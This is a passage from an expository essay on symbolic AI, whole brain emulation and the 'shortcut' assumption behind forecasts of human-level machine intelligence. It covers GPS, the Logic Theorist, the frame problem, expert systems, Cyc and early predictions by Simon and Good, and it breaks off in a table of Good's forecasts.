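# Symbolic AI, brain emulation and the assumption of a shortcut to human-level machine intelligence

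## The two routes and the shortcut assumption

Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do, such as planning a trip, learning a trade or proving a theorem. Definitions vary slightly. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, described the field's ultimate aim as programs that "can solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans". Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, use "AI" to mean any machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a person's. Neither definition specifies how to build such a machine.

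Symbolic AI and whole brain emulation are two very different proposals for building human-level machine intelligence. In symbolic AI, programmers represent knowledge as explicit symbols, and the program reasons by applying written rules to those symbols and searching through the possibilities. In whole brain emulation, engineers scan a particular brain in detail and run a computer model of it that behaves as the original would.

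### Two ways to plan a journey

Suppose two teams each want a machine that can plan a journey from Leeds to Lisbon.

The first team writes a planning program. According to McCarthy, such programs start from general facts about the world (especially about what actions do), facts about the particular situation, and a goal. They then generate a strategy, usually a sequence of actions. The team writes down that a certain train moves a traveller from Leeds to Manchester Airport, that a certain flight moves a traveller with a ticket from Manchester to Lisbon, and that buying a ticket costs money and leaves the traveller with a ticket. The program tries out chains of these actions until it finds one that begins in Leeds and ends in Lisbon. The team can point to the line of code or the stored fact behind every step of the plan, but it also has to supply every fact the program needs. If nobody writes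 down that travellers need a passport, the program will produce plans that fail at the border because they don't include one.

The second team finds a person who plans journeys well, scans that person's brain, and builds a model in which each simulated neuron responds to its inputs as the real one did. Then it runs the model and asks it how to get to Lisbon, without having written anything about trains. The team needs to know a good deal about the parts, such as how a neuron of a given type responds to a signal and how strongly one cell drives another, but not why this particular wiring produces a sensible itinerary. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the result as intelligence achieved by copying the biological kind "without necessarily understanding it".

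The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) defines the goal of emulation as a computational model that matches the brain's internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". A program that imitated a person's travel plans but worked quite differently inside would not count. The report lists the capabilities emulation requires: recording what a brain does, mapping its structure, and running the model with some kind of body. Even the people who want to copy a brain do not expect to copy every molecule, so they differ from the first team in how much they leave out.

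The teams also end up with different things. The first has a useful journey planner, but it is far from human-level machine intelligence until somebody extends it to everything else people think about. The second, if the copy works, has a machine that can do whatever the original person could do, including plan journeys. Otherwise, the second team may have nothing it can use as a planner.

### Good old-fashioned AI, and what lies between the routes

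The symbolic route is often called "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, a name the philosopher John Haugeland coined in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. He used it for the view that people deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, and that this capacity for reasonable thought amounts to an internal, automatic manipulation of symbols. A symbol here is a discrete item with a definite meaning, such as a token that stands for "cat", so the unlabelled numbers inside a neural network do not qualify. Haugeland also did not mean programs built only to do one narrow job.

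He used the term to ask two questions, whether GOFAI can produce human-level intelligence in a machine and whether it is the main way in which brains produce intelligence. Herbert Simon, who had co-written some of the first reasoning programs, had speculated in 1963 that the answer to both was yes. But the questions are separate, because a symbol-manipulating machine might do everything a brain does even if brains do not work by manipulating symbols. McCarthy took this view, writing that AI "does not have to confine itself to methods that are biologically observable". A shortcut that bypasses the brain requires a yes only to the first question. A yes to the second would still help, because researchers could then hope to learn the rules by watching people solve problems, without examining their brains.

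Early researchers passed over the brain partly for practical reasons. Haugeland, interviewed by Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), recalled that a research programme needed hypotheses it could test, and that brain science at the time was too "low level" to supply them. When computers arrived in the early 1950s, people realised that they could carry out any precisely specified operation on any precisely specified symbols, and that arithmetic was only a special case. Logic is an operation on symbols, and people had associated logic with thinking since Aristotle. On this account, researchers chose the symbol level because they had tools for it, without anyone first showing that the biology was irrelevant. By the mid-1980s many younger scientists were moving on to networks of artificial neurons, which is why Haugeland could call the older approach old-fashioned.

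Those networks fall somewhere between the two routes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that predates his book of the same name, describes a spectrum from the "completely unnatural techniques" of good old-fashioned AI, through architectures modelled more closely on the brain, to whole brain emulation. Deep learning is in the middle. Engineers train large networks of simple artificial neurons on data, so the networks learn their behaviour instead of having it programmed by hand. The artificial neurons are partly inspired by biology, but the trained network doesn't copy anyone's brain. Neuromorphic AI is closer to emulation because its designers deliberately borrow working principles from the brain, though they don't copy a particular brain either.

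The approaches in the middle of the spectrum are as old as those at its ends. Dreyfus (1991) traces the split to the early years of computing, when one faction saw the computer as a system for manipulating mental symbols and another saw it as a medium for modelling the brain. The first took problem solving as its model of intelligence and used logic, while the second took learning and used statistics. Deep learning descends from the second faction, but its practitioners don't map brains. So a person can abandon symbolic AI entirely and still assume there is a shortcut to human-level machine intelligence.

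### Three claims inside one assumption

The bet is that human-level intelligence does not require a copy of the brain, and that skipping the copy saves time. "Shortcut assumption" is a plain description of this idea, and not an established technical term. The idea contains three claims, which people often accept or reject as a bundle:

- (a) Knowledge: researchers can find the principles of intelligence without mapping the brain.
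- (b) Computation: most of the brain's processing is dispensable, so a machine can match a person while doing far less of it.
- (c) Time: a machine built by the shortcut will arrive before a working emulation does.

Claim (a) is easy to confuse with a broader one. A critical review in The New York Review of Books attributed to defenders of AI the thesis that facts about actual brains are irrelevant to the study of the mind, because the mind is abstract, like software, and any computer with the right program would have one. Supporters of emulation accept half of this. They too expect the right program on a computer to be enough, or there would be no point in running the copy. But they doubt that anyone will work out the program without consulting a brain, and claim (a) is about whether someone could. It can hold even if brain science turns out to be quite helpful, as long as researchers could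 have found the program without the map.

The clearest statement of claim (b) comes from Armstrong and his co-authors, discussing the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. One of the organisers, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed the IBM 701, a computer with 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Armstrong and colleagues write that such machines were so much simpler than a brain that any assumption that AI was buildable was also an assumption "that most of the human brain's processing was wasted". They add that this was neither obviously wrong nor obviously right at the time. This is their reconstruction. They do not quote any organiser as saying that the brain wastes its effort, and they acknowledge that identifying implicit assumptions is somewhat subjective. Even so, anyone who expected to succeed with the hardware of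 the day, or anything close to it, would have found this assumption hard to avoid.

McCarthy, another of the organisers, came close to saying this outright half a century later. He wrote in 2007 that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them", though he acknowledged that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas. His view is a very strong form of claim (b), as it implies that sufficient hardware existed by about 1977, and he gave no calculation to support it.

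Bostrom gives a careful version of claim (c). He thought biology-inspired approaches were more certain to succeed eventually, because researchers can take apart, piece by piece, the one physical system already known to have general intelligence, but that some unnatural or hybrid approach "might well get there sooner". McCarthy also described a race between two lines of research, one that imitates human psychology or physiology and one that studies the problems the world presents, and said that both seemed to be moving slowly. His biological line is broader than emulation, since it includes people who only imitate human psychology. He expected both lines to succeed eventually and did not say which would succeed first.

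### How the claims come apart

Chess shows that (a) can hold where (b) looks doubtful. Programmers built machines that beat the best human players without mapping anyone's brain, but the machines needed a great deal of computation. McCarthy said that beating a world champion by brute force required examining 200 million positions per second, and complained that chess programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding. A human player mentally divides a position into parts, analyses them separately and then considers how they interact. Programs that lacked this mechanism made up for it with thousands of times as much computation or, in IBM's Deep Blue, many millions of times as much.

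The chess example shows that engineers who understand a task poorly can sometimes still build a machine that does it, by using more computation. It does not settle whether a machine needs more total processing than a brain, because McCarthy does not count the processing done by a grandmaster's neurons. He concluded more generally that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its designers have not understood the mechanisms that do the task efficiently. If the same is true of intelligence as a whole, the first machine built by a shortcut might need at least as much processing as a brain.

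The opposite case is just as coherent. Perhaps most of what neurons do is housekeeping, or a roundabout way of getting results that a computer could get with little computation, but nobody can tell which parts are essential until they have a detailed model of a brain to experiment on. Then (b) is true and (a) is false. The second team in the travel example would build its enormous copy, switch off one piece after another, and find that a small remainder still plans the trip to Lisbon. The team could then build an efficient machine, but only because it had emulated the brain first.

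Claims (a) and (b) together do not imply (c). The principles of intelligence might be discoverable by pure thought and take little computing power to run, but still take two centuries to discover, while better microscopes and bigger computers make emulation feasible within one century. Claim (c) can also be true even if (b) is false, if computers as powerful as a brain become affordable long before anyone can scan a brain.

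### What this means for a forecast

Anyone who gives a date for human-level machine intelligence has taken a position on these claims. Armstrong and colleagues advise readers of a forecast to look for such assumptions, including unconscious ones, because the real disagreements tend to be there. They give the example of an expert who says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain level of ability, then predicts the date from Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power. The trend is well supported, but the required level is the expert's judgement and may depend on claim (b). Setting it at the brain's own processing rate doesn't rely on (b), while setting it at a thousandth of that rate relies on it heavily. On McCarthy's view, the exercise has no purpose, because hardware has been good enough since the 1970s and its growth can't be used to predict when someone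 will find the missing ideas.

Claim (a) affects how precise a forecast can be. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that people reach by grind, meaning known work and enough resources, from goals that need insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas. They regard this as a difference of degree. Project managers can estimate grind tolerably well. Insight is harder to predict, and their example is the year in which a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that has been open since the nineteenth century. They judge that the forecasts for whole brain emulation are among the few that make a convincing case that grind is enough. A forecaster who accepts (a) and counts on the shortcut may therefore be choosing the quicker route, but its length is harder to estimate. McCarthy went further and concluded that if human-level AI needs fundamental new ideas, as he said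 most researchers believed, nobody can predict when it will arrive.

Whether a forecaster accepts claim (c) determines which route the date should be based on. Human-level machine intelligence will arrive by whichever route succeeds first, so a forecaster who rejects (c) should study microscopes and neuroscience, while one who accepts it can treat emulation as a fallback in case the shortcut fails. Few people are certain either way, so a single date leaves out much of what they believe. If someone predicts success in twenty years through a shortcut but gives that shortcut even odds of existing, the prediction covers only half of the probability, and the forecaster still needs a date for the case where no shortcut exists.

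## How symbolic AI was meant to reach general intelligence

From the mid-1950s until at least the 1980s, most AI researchers who expected a shortcut to human-level intelligence thought symbolic AI would provide it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did more than anyone to explain how it could. They built two of the first reasoning programs with the programmer Cliff Shaw, and set out the theory behind that work in their 1975 Turing Award lecture.

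### Symbols, expressions and search

Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, start from physical patterns, such as the contents of a computer's memory. A symbol is such a pattern, and symbols joined together make an expression. "Lisbon" could be a symbol, and "this flight goes from Manchester to Lisbon" an expression. The machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the machine can carry out, so a programmer can store a rule as data and have the machine follow it.

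On this account, stating a problem means supplying a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. The machine solves the problem when it generates a candidate that passes the test. In chess the test is easy to write, because checkmate has an exact definition, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. So a chess program generates the possible moves, then the possible replies to each, then the replies to those. The possibilities form a tree in which each branch is a move.

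A better generator can greatly shrink the tree. Newell and Simon's example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A program could try one number after another for X. It could also compare the equation with the target form, X = something, and remove the differences by subtracting CX and then B from both sides, then dividing by A − C. Every step brings the equation closer to the answer, so the tree has a single branch. Newell and Simon consider a program that works this way more intelligent, even though it searches far less.

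### Means-ends analysis, worked through

The algebra program uses a simple form of means-ends analysis, which finds a difference between the present state and the goal, then chooses an action that reduces it. Newell, Simon and Shaw made this method the core of the General Problem Solver (GPS), which appeared in about 1957. Newell and Simon described the program in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* at the end of 1958. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the program needed a set of states, operators that change one state into another, a procedure for finding differences, and a table linking each difference to operators that might reduce it.

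Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* gives the example of a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school, but the car won't start because it needs a new battery. The computer scientist Peter Norvig later turned this story into six operators for a small version of GPS. In plain English, the operators are as follows.

| Operator | Needs | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive son to school | son at home; car works | son at school | son at home |
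| Shop installs battery | car needs battery; shop knows problem; shop has money | car works | nothing |
| Tell shop the problem | in communication with shop | shop knows problem | nothing |
| Telephone shop | know phone number | in communication with shop | nothing |
| Look up number | have phone book | know phone number | nothing |
| Give shop money | have money | shop has money | have money |

At the start the son is at home, the car needs a battery, and the parent has money and a phone book. The goal is "son at school". The program then works backwards:

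1. It compares the state with the goal and finds that "son at school" is missing.
2. It looks for an operator that adds the missing fact and finds driving. Driving needs the son at home, which is true, and a working car, which is false.
3. It makes "car works" a subgoal. Only the battery operator adds that fact, and the shop has neither the information nor the money it needs.
4. It makes "shop knows problem" a subgoal, which leads back through telling and telephoning to looking up the number. The parent has a phone book, so this step is possible at once.
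5. It treats "shop has money" in the same way, and the parent can pay immediately.

The programmer Hakan Kjellerstrand, who rewrote the example in another language, lists the finished plan: look up the number, telephone the shop, tell it the problem, give it money, have it install the battery, and drive to school. The program considers only operators that would supply something missing, so means-ends analysis usually involves much less searching than trying every action in every order.

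Much of GPS's work was on logic. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a reference page, reproduces a run from the 1972 book in which the program turned "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The run made three changes and took sixteen goals and subgoals. R was on the wrong side, so GPS first swapped the two halves. The left half now had an "if ... then" where the goal had an "or". GPS tried one rule but dropped it, because making the expression fit the rule was no easier than the problem it already had. It then used another rule to turn "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", and a last swap put Q first.

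The General Problem Solver (GPS) was less general than its name suggested. It could only handle "well-defined" problems, such as proofs, word puzzles and chess. Its procedure was general, but for each new kind of problem somebody had to write the states and operators it used.

### What the Logic Theorist proved

The Logic Theorist, a predecessor of GPS, gave the symbolic approach its first striking result. Newell and Simon described it in a RAND Corporation report dated June 15, 1956. The team tested it on the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, looking for axioms or earlier theorems that implied it.

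The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was better than the published one, according to the history page *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the team tried to publish a short article with the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not print it.

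The history page also says the program proved theorems as well as a talented mathematician could. That seems generous, because these are elementary theorems about how "and", "or", "not" and "if" combine. A clerk can check any of them by listing every combination of true and false for its letters, and four letters have only sixteen. The method was more interesting. The team's paper *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) presents the program as a case study in how difficult problems can be solved at all. It explores the use of heuristics, which are rules of thumb that point the search in a promising direction without guaranteeing success.

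### The physical symbol system hypothesis

By 1975 Newell and Simon had drawn a general hypothesis from two decades of such programs: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system is the kind of machine described above, with symbols, expressions and processes. They use "general intelligent action" to mean intelligence of the same scope as people's, which is the ability to act in ways that suit one's ends and surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. This is close to what this report means by human-level machine intelligence.

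The hypothesis has two halves, and they need different evidence.

The "necessary" half of the hypothesis means that any generally intelligent system, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon's evidence for this came from psychology. They had asked people to think aloud while solving problems, took many of the ideas for GPS from the transcripts, and compared what the programs did with what the people did.

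According to the "sufficient" half, engineers could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. The evidence was a growing collection of programs that played games, proved theorems, scheduled work and handled some language. Newell and Simon also pointed out that psychologists had no rival theory specific enough to turn into a program. The lack of a rival was a reason to pursue the hypothesis in 1975, but it was only weak evidence that none could exist.

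Only the sufficient half, which is about machines, matters for the shortcut, just as only the machine question mattered of Haugeland's two. Claim (a), that researchers can find the principles of intelligence without mapping the brain, depends on that half.

But the sufficient half doesn't fully establish claim (a), because it implies only that a suitable arrangement exists, and people still have to find it. To support the rest of the claim, Newell and Simon cited the field's record. They wrote that any limits to the hypothesis had not yet become apparent, and that the pace so far had depended mainly on the modest resources available and the labour each new system required. So the case for the shortcut was partly an extrapolation from proofs and puzzles to everything else people think about.

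The sufficient half is also nearly empty if every pattern in a computer's memory counts as a symbol. A computer running a brain emulation would be manipulating such patterns too, so a successful emulation would confirm the sufficient half without offering any shortcut. Claim (a) needs symbols in Haugeland's narrower sense, such as "car" and "battery".

### Combinatorial explosion

If a program has b choices at each step and needs d steps to reach its goal, there are b^d possible paths. With 10 choices and 20 steps, there are 10^20 paths, and a computer that examined a million paths a second would need about three million years to go through them. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps deeper in the same time, because each extra step multiplies the work by ten.

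This is the combinatorial explosion, and heuristics were the main defence against it. A heuristic that discards a fixed share of the choices at every step slows the growth in paths, but the growth is still exponential. If it discards seven of the ten choices at every step, the 20-step problem has 3^20 paths, about 3.5 billion, and the original computer finishes in under an hour. With the same heuristic, a 40-step problem has about 1.2 × 10^19 paths, and the same computer needs around 385,000 years.

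Newell and Simon thought selective generators only postponed the combinatorial explosion, except in highly structured cases like the algebra problem, where the branching factor b falls to one. They listed other aids, such as always continuing from the position that appears closest to the goal, and called the whole family "weak methods", for use when a system knows too little to avoid searching. A heuristic can also be wrong, and the program may then discard the only branch that contains a solution.

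People seemed to avoid this problem. Chess programs in the 1970s sometimes searched trees of a million branches or more, while the strongest grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attributed much of a master's advantage to memory, which they thought made the larger search unnecessary. They estimated that master-level play requires recognising something like 50,000 patterns on the board, each associated with moves worth considering.

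They concluded that brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess. Deep Blue later beat the world champion with a very large search, so they underestimated how well hardware could cope with the explosion of possible move sequences. But chess is a favourable case for brute force because, unlike the problem of a parent with a broken-down car, it has a short list of legal moves at each turn and an exact rule for who has won.

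### Common sense and the frame problem

To plan in the everyday world, a program needs a description of what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. What an action leaves unchanged turned out to be surprisingly awkward to write down, and John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969.

The school example has ten facts and six operators, which makes 60 pairs of a fact and an operator. Only eight pairs involve a change, and these are the six additions and two removals in the table. If a programmer writes only those eight changes as statements in ordinary logic, the program can't conclude that the parent still owns a phone book after driving to school, because nothing follows from what the programmer leaves out. The program would need another 52 statements, one for each pair in which the operator leaves the fact unchanged. With a thousand facts and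 a thousand operators, it would need nearly a million.

Norvig's program avoids this with the convention that anything an operator doesn't mention stays as it was. This saves a great deal of writing, but it requires each operator to list every change, and the battery operator's list is incomplete. Installing the battery adds "car works" but does not remove "car needs battery", a change that a person would infer without being told. Both facts are therefore in the program's memory when the plan is finished. This does no harm here, because no later step depends on the stale fact, but if the program were extended to manage the household's shopping, it might order a second battery.

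Logicians have since found compact ways to state that facts persist unless something changes them, and many regard the technical problem as largely solved. The wider problem is how a machine finds, among everything it knows, the few facts that matter in a particular case. For example, the plan to drive to the nursery is pointless on a Saturday, because the nursery is closed. A programmer can add "nursery is open" to the conditions for driving there, then a condition about flooded roads, then one about a feverish child, and there is no obvious place to stop. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based much of his critique of the field on this kind of everyday know-how.

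This was a more serious difficulty for claim (a) than the combinatorial explosion. Faster computers and better heuristics help with search, at least for a while, but they don't give a program knowledge that nobody thought to enter.

### Moravec's paradox

The programs of the period did better at some tasks people find hard than at tasks people find easy. Newell and Simon summarised the position in 1975. A few programs worked at an expert professional level, including Arthur Samuel's draughts program and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules. In chess and some kinds of theorem proving, programs performed like competent amateurs. Programs that had to recognise a scene, understand speech or steer a robot through real space were nowhere near human levels.

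The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known statement of this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to build elaborate machinery for both. People find these abilities effortless because the machinery works without their attention. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and may be much simpler, even though it feels difficult.

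Newell and Simon's partial explanation was that the human eye and ear have built-in structures that process many signals in parallel. Both explanations matter for claim (b), that most of the brain's processing is dispensable. If a large share of that processing goes into perception and movement, the early programs dealt with the part of intelligence that needs the least computation. In that case, a proof found on a 1950s computer was poor evidence that the rest of intelligence would run on similar hardware.

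The paradox doesn't refute claim (b), because the brain may still handle vision and movement inefficiently. A machine may also be able to do nearly all *intellectual* work without being able to walk, but much of that work concerns physical things, which people learn about by looking at them and handling them.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, went further. In 1990 he argued that a robot didn't need a symbolic description of its surroundings, because it could use its sensors to consult the world directly, and he built robots that moved around this way. They suggested that writing everything down in symbols was an unnecessarily indirect way to get a robot to move around a room. They couldn't refute either half of the physical symbol system hypothesis, however, because the hypothesis is about general intelligence, which they lacked.

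### Entering the knowledge by hand

If programs failed because they lacked knowledge, an obvious fix was to add more. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the work on DENDRAL with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, found that the program improved as his team added more of what expert chemists knew. He summed this up as "in the knowledge lies the power".

The result was the expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, to one kind of problem. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, had about 450 rules. It did as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors.

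The best-known commercial example was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers ordered the company's VAX computers as collections of parts, and someone had to check that the parts fitted together and that none were missing. A typical rule would be that if an order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, the program adds a controller. Configuring an order could take 90 days by hand, and R1 reduced this to about 90 minutes. Published estimates put the company's savings at $25 million to $40 million a year by the mid-1980s.

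R1 also dealt with the combinatorial explosion in the way the algebra example illustrates. Its rules captured so much about how VAX parts fit together that it rarely had to undo a choice, and its search tree hardly branched. But the rules grew from hundreds to thousands, and Digital's staff had to keep revising them as the product range changed. None of the knowledge in them carried over to other subjects.

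Douglas Lenat thought expert systems had nothing to fall back on when a case lay outside their speciality. His example was a medical program that might diagnose measles when given a description of a rusty old car, because it has rules about spots but none about cars. People in unfamiliar situations fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies with distant subjects, and Lenat wanted a machine that could do both.

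In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Its staff entered facts too obvious to appear in print, such as that people stop buying things once they are dead. Lenat hoped that once the program had enough of these facts, it could learn the rest by reading ordinary text. In the terms introduced earlier, he was trying to substitute a very large amount of grind for a missing insight.

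Cyc contained about a million assertions by 1994 and more than 24 million by 2017, after well over a thousand person-years of work. Lenat led the project until his death in 2023. Cycorp, the company that grew out of it, sold the system for specialised uses. But after almost four decades, Cyc could not learn whatever it needed by reading, let alone match human intelligence.

How much this counts against claim (a) depends on why Cyc fell short. A supporter can say that a thousand person-years is a small amount of work for encoding all of common sense, and that the project might have passed some threshold with ten times as much. But more assertions don't by themselves help a program pick out the relevant ones, and they can make the search harder because each one adds possible steps to a chain of reasoning. Cyc is one project with one design, so it can't prove that hand-entered knowledge will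 never be enough. It is fairly strong evidence that the approach is slow, which matters for claim (c), that the shortcut will arrive before emulation does.

### Where the methods work

Defenders of symbolic AI can point out that its methods have kept working in the areas that suit them. Route planners search maps for the shortest path with methods descended from the early search programs. Other planning programs schedule factories and spacecraft. Proof checkers verify each step of a mathematical argument against fixed rules. Engineers now often combine symbolic tools with neural networks.

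Logic solvers are perhaps the best reply to the argument from combinatorial explosion. These programs take a large formula of yes-or-no variables and determine whether any combination of values makes it true. With n variables there are 2^n combinations, so a formula with 300 variables has more combinations than the observable universe has atoms. Yet chip designers routinely use solvers on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. Formulas from real circuits have a lot of structure, which the solvers use to rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. Solvers still fail on some specially constructed formulas with a few hundred variables. So b^d describes search by a program that has no useful information about its problem, which is roughly what Newell and Simon had argued.

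Newell stayed with symbolic AI despite the limits of its first programs. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), after the early successes he concentrated on finding and overcoming the inflexibilities that kept those programs from growing into a general theory of the mind. In his last decade this work centred on Soar, a system he and his colleagues built as a single framework for many kinds of thinking.

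Bounded domains are a doubtful guide to general intelligence, however, because somebody has already decided how to represent the problem. Newell and Simon illustrated how much the representation can matter with a chessboard of 64 squares from which two diagonally opposite corners have been cut. The problem is whether 31 tiles, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62. A program could search through a vast number of arrangements, but it needs no search if it represents the board by the number of squares of each colour. The missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each tile covers one square of each colour, so the tiles cannot cover the board.

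Someone who sees the board in terms of colours has nearly solved the problem before starting to search. Newell and Simon wrote that the discovery of such representations was "largely unexplored territory", and that how a system creates a suitable problem space for a new situation was still at the frontier of research. People supply the representations for GPS, R1 and the modern logic solver.

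## What researchers predicted between 1955 and 1973, and why

Several of AI's founders began to predict how far the field would get, and how soon, when it had only a handful of working programs. Later writers usually quote these forecasts in a line or two, without the surrounding text. Luke Muehlhauser went back to many of the originals for the Open Philanthropy Project. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), he placed the peak of the optimism between 1956 and 1973, but judged that people commonly exaggerate some of the best-known predictions.

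### The Dartmouth proposal

On August 31, 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College (*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*). They started from the conjecture that researchers could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so exactly that a machine could simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

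In the proposal, the four organisers expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems if a well-chosen group worked together for a summer. This was ambitious, but far short of expecting to solve them all, and the proposal gives no date for human-level machine intelligence.

They also touched on claim (b), that most of the brain's processing is dispensable. They acknowledged that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They thought the main problem was that nobody could yet write programs that made full use of the machines. They didn't estimate the brain's capacity, so readers couldn't tell how large the shortfall might be.

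The organisers put neuron nets on the agenda and asked how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on neural nets and built a machine that simulated learning in them. Rochester had simulated nerve nets on computers to test theories in neurophysiology. But the organisers thought the subject needed more theory, and they did not propose to map a real brain.

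### Simon's ten years and twenty years

Herbert Simon made the first famous dated predictions in 1957, in a talk to the Operations Research Society of America written with Allen Newell. Operations researchers used mathematics to help organisations make decisions. Simon told them that their methods worked on well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. But most of an executive's important decisions, he said, were ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words, not numbers. Simon argued that heuristic programs had begun to solve problems of this kind.

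Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the four predictions that followed. Simon expected that within ten years:

- a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
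- most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about them.

Simon's broadest claim had no ten-year deadline. He said that machines' abilities would grow until "in a visible future" they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant by "a visible future", although the ten-year predictions suggest he was thinking of the next few decades.

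Simon warned his audience that successful heuristic programs were "still very few" and described most of them. One program learned to tell pictures of the letter A from pictures of the letter O. The Logic Theorist proved theorems. One computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, another played a fair game of draughts, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina's counterpoint. The variety was impressive for a young field, but each program did only one thing, and Simon was extrapolating from that variety to everything people think about.

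The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print that it was "irresponsible" to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without carefully stating what those words meant, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. Simon and Newell answered that they meant exactly what people mean when they apply those words to human beings. This made their claim clear, but it also raised the standard their handful of programs had to meet.

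The chess prediction is the easiest to check. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after the talk and thirty after Simon's deadline. At least one chess player had expected the prediction to fail. In a recollection on Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he says he laughed when he read about the chess program behind it, because he "knew too much about chess".

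Meeting Simon's date would have required both faster machines and better programs. Deep Blue ran about 1.5 trillion instructions per second, according to MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Six years later, Deep Junior played at the same level with about a hundredth of that. Better programming could therefore replace a great deal of hardware, but even Deep Junior's 15 billion instructions per second were far beyond any computer of 1967.

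By the end of the 1980s, chess programmers were making the opposite mistake, expecting progress to take longer than it did. In 1989 the chess master David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human champion. Of the 43 whose answers MIRI reports, one correctly named 1997, 13 named earlier years, 28 named later years, including 11 who chose 2010 or after, and one said it would never happen.

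Simon made his other famous forecast in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, or by 1980. People sometimes misdate the forecast to 1965 because it reappeared that year in *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), a collection of his writing on automation.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level machine intelligence here, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. These included manual work in rough surroundings, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact.

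Comparative advantage, however, depends on relative productivity, not on who can do a job at all. Suppose a machine drafts contracts twenty times as fast as a person and moves earth twice as fast. If such machines are scarce, the owner will use this one for contracts and hire a person to move earth, although the machine is faster at both. So Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do every job and that people would still do some of them. He himself distinguished between what machines could do technologically and what people would do economically.

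The passage therefore only partly weakens the usual reading. Simon was mainly forecasting the pattern of jobs in 1980, and he didn't picture machines that were equally good at everything. He expected physical work in untidy places to be relatively hard for them, almost three decades before Moravec published his paradox. But his claim about technical capability was sweeping, and no machine of 1980 came close to fulfilling it.

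### Good's artificial brain

The mathematician I. J. Good made more forecasts with dates than anyone else in the period. The first was in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), a research lecture at IBM. Muehlhauser quotes it and three later ones.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989) |
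| 1962 | Machines that transform science and design better machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000, "more probable than not" |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

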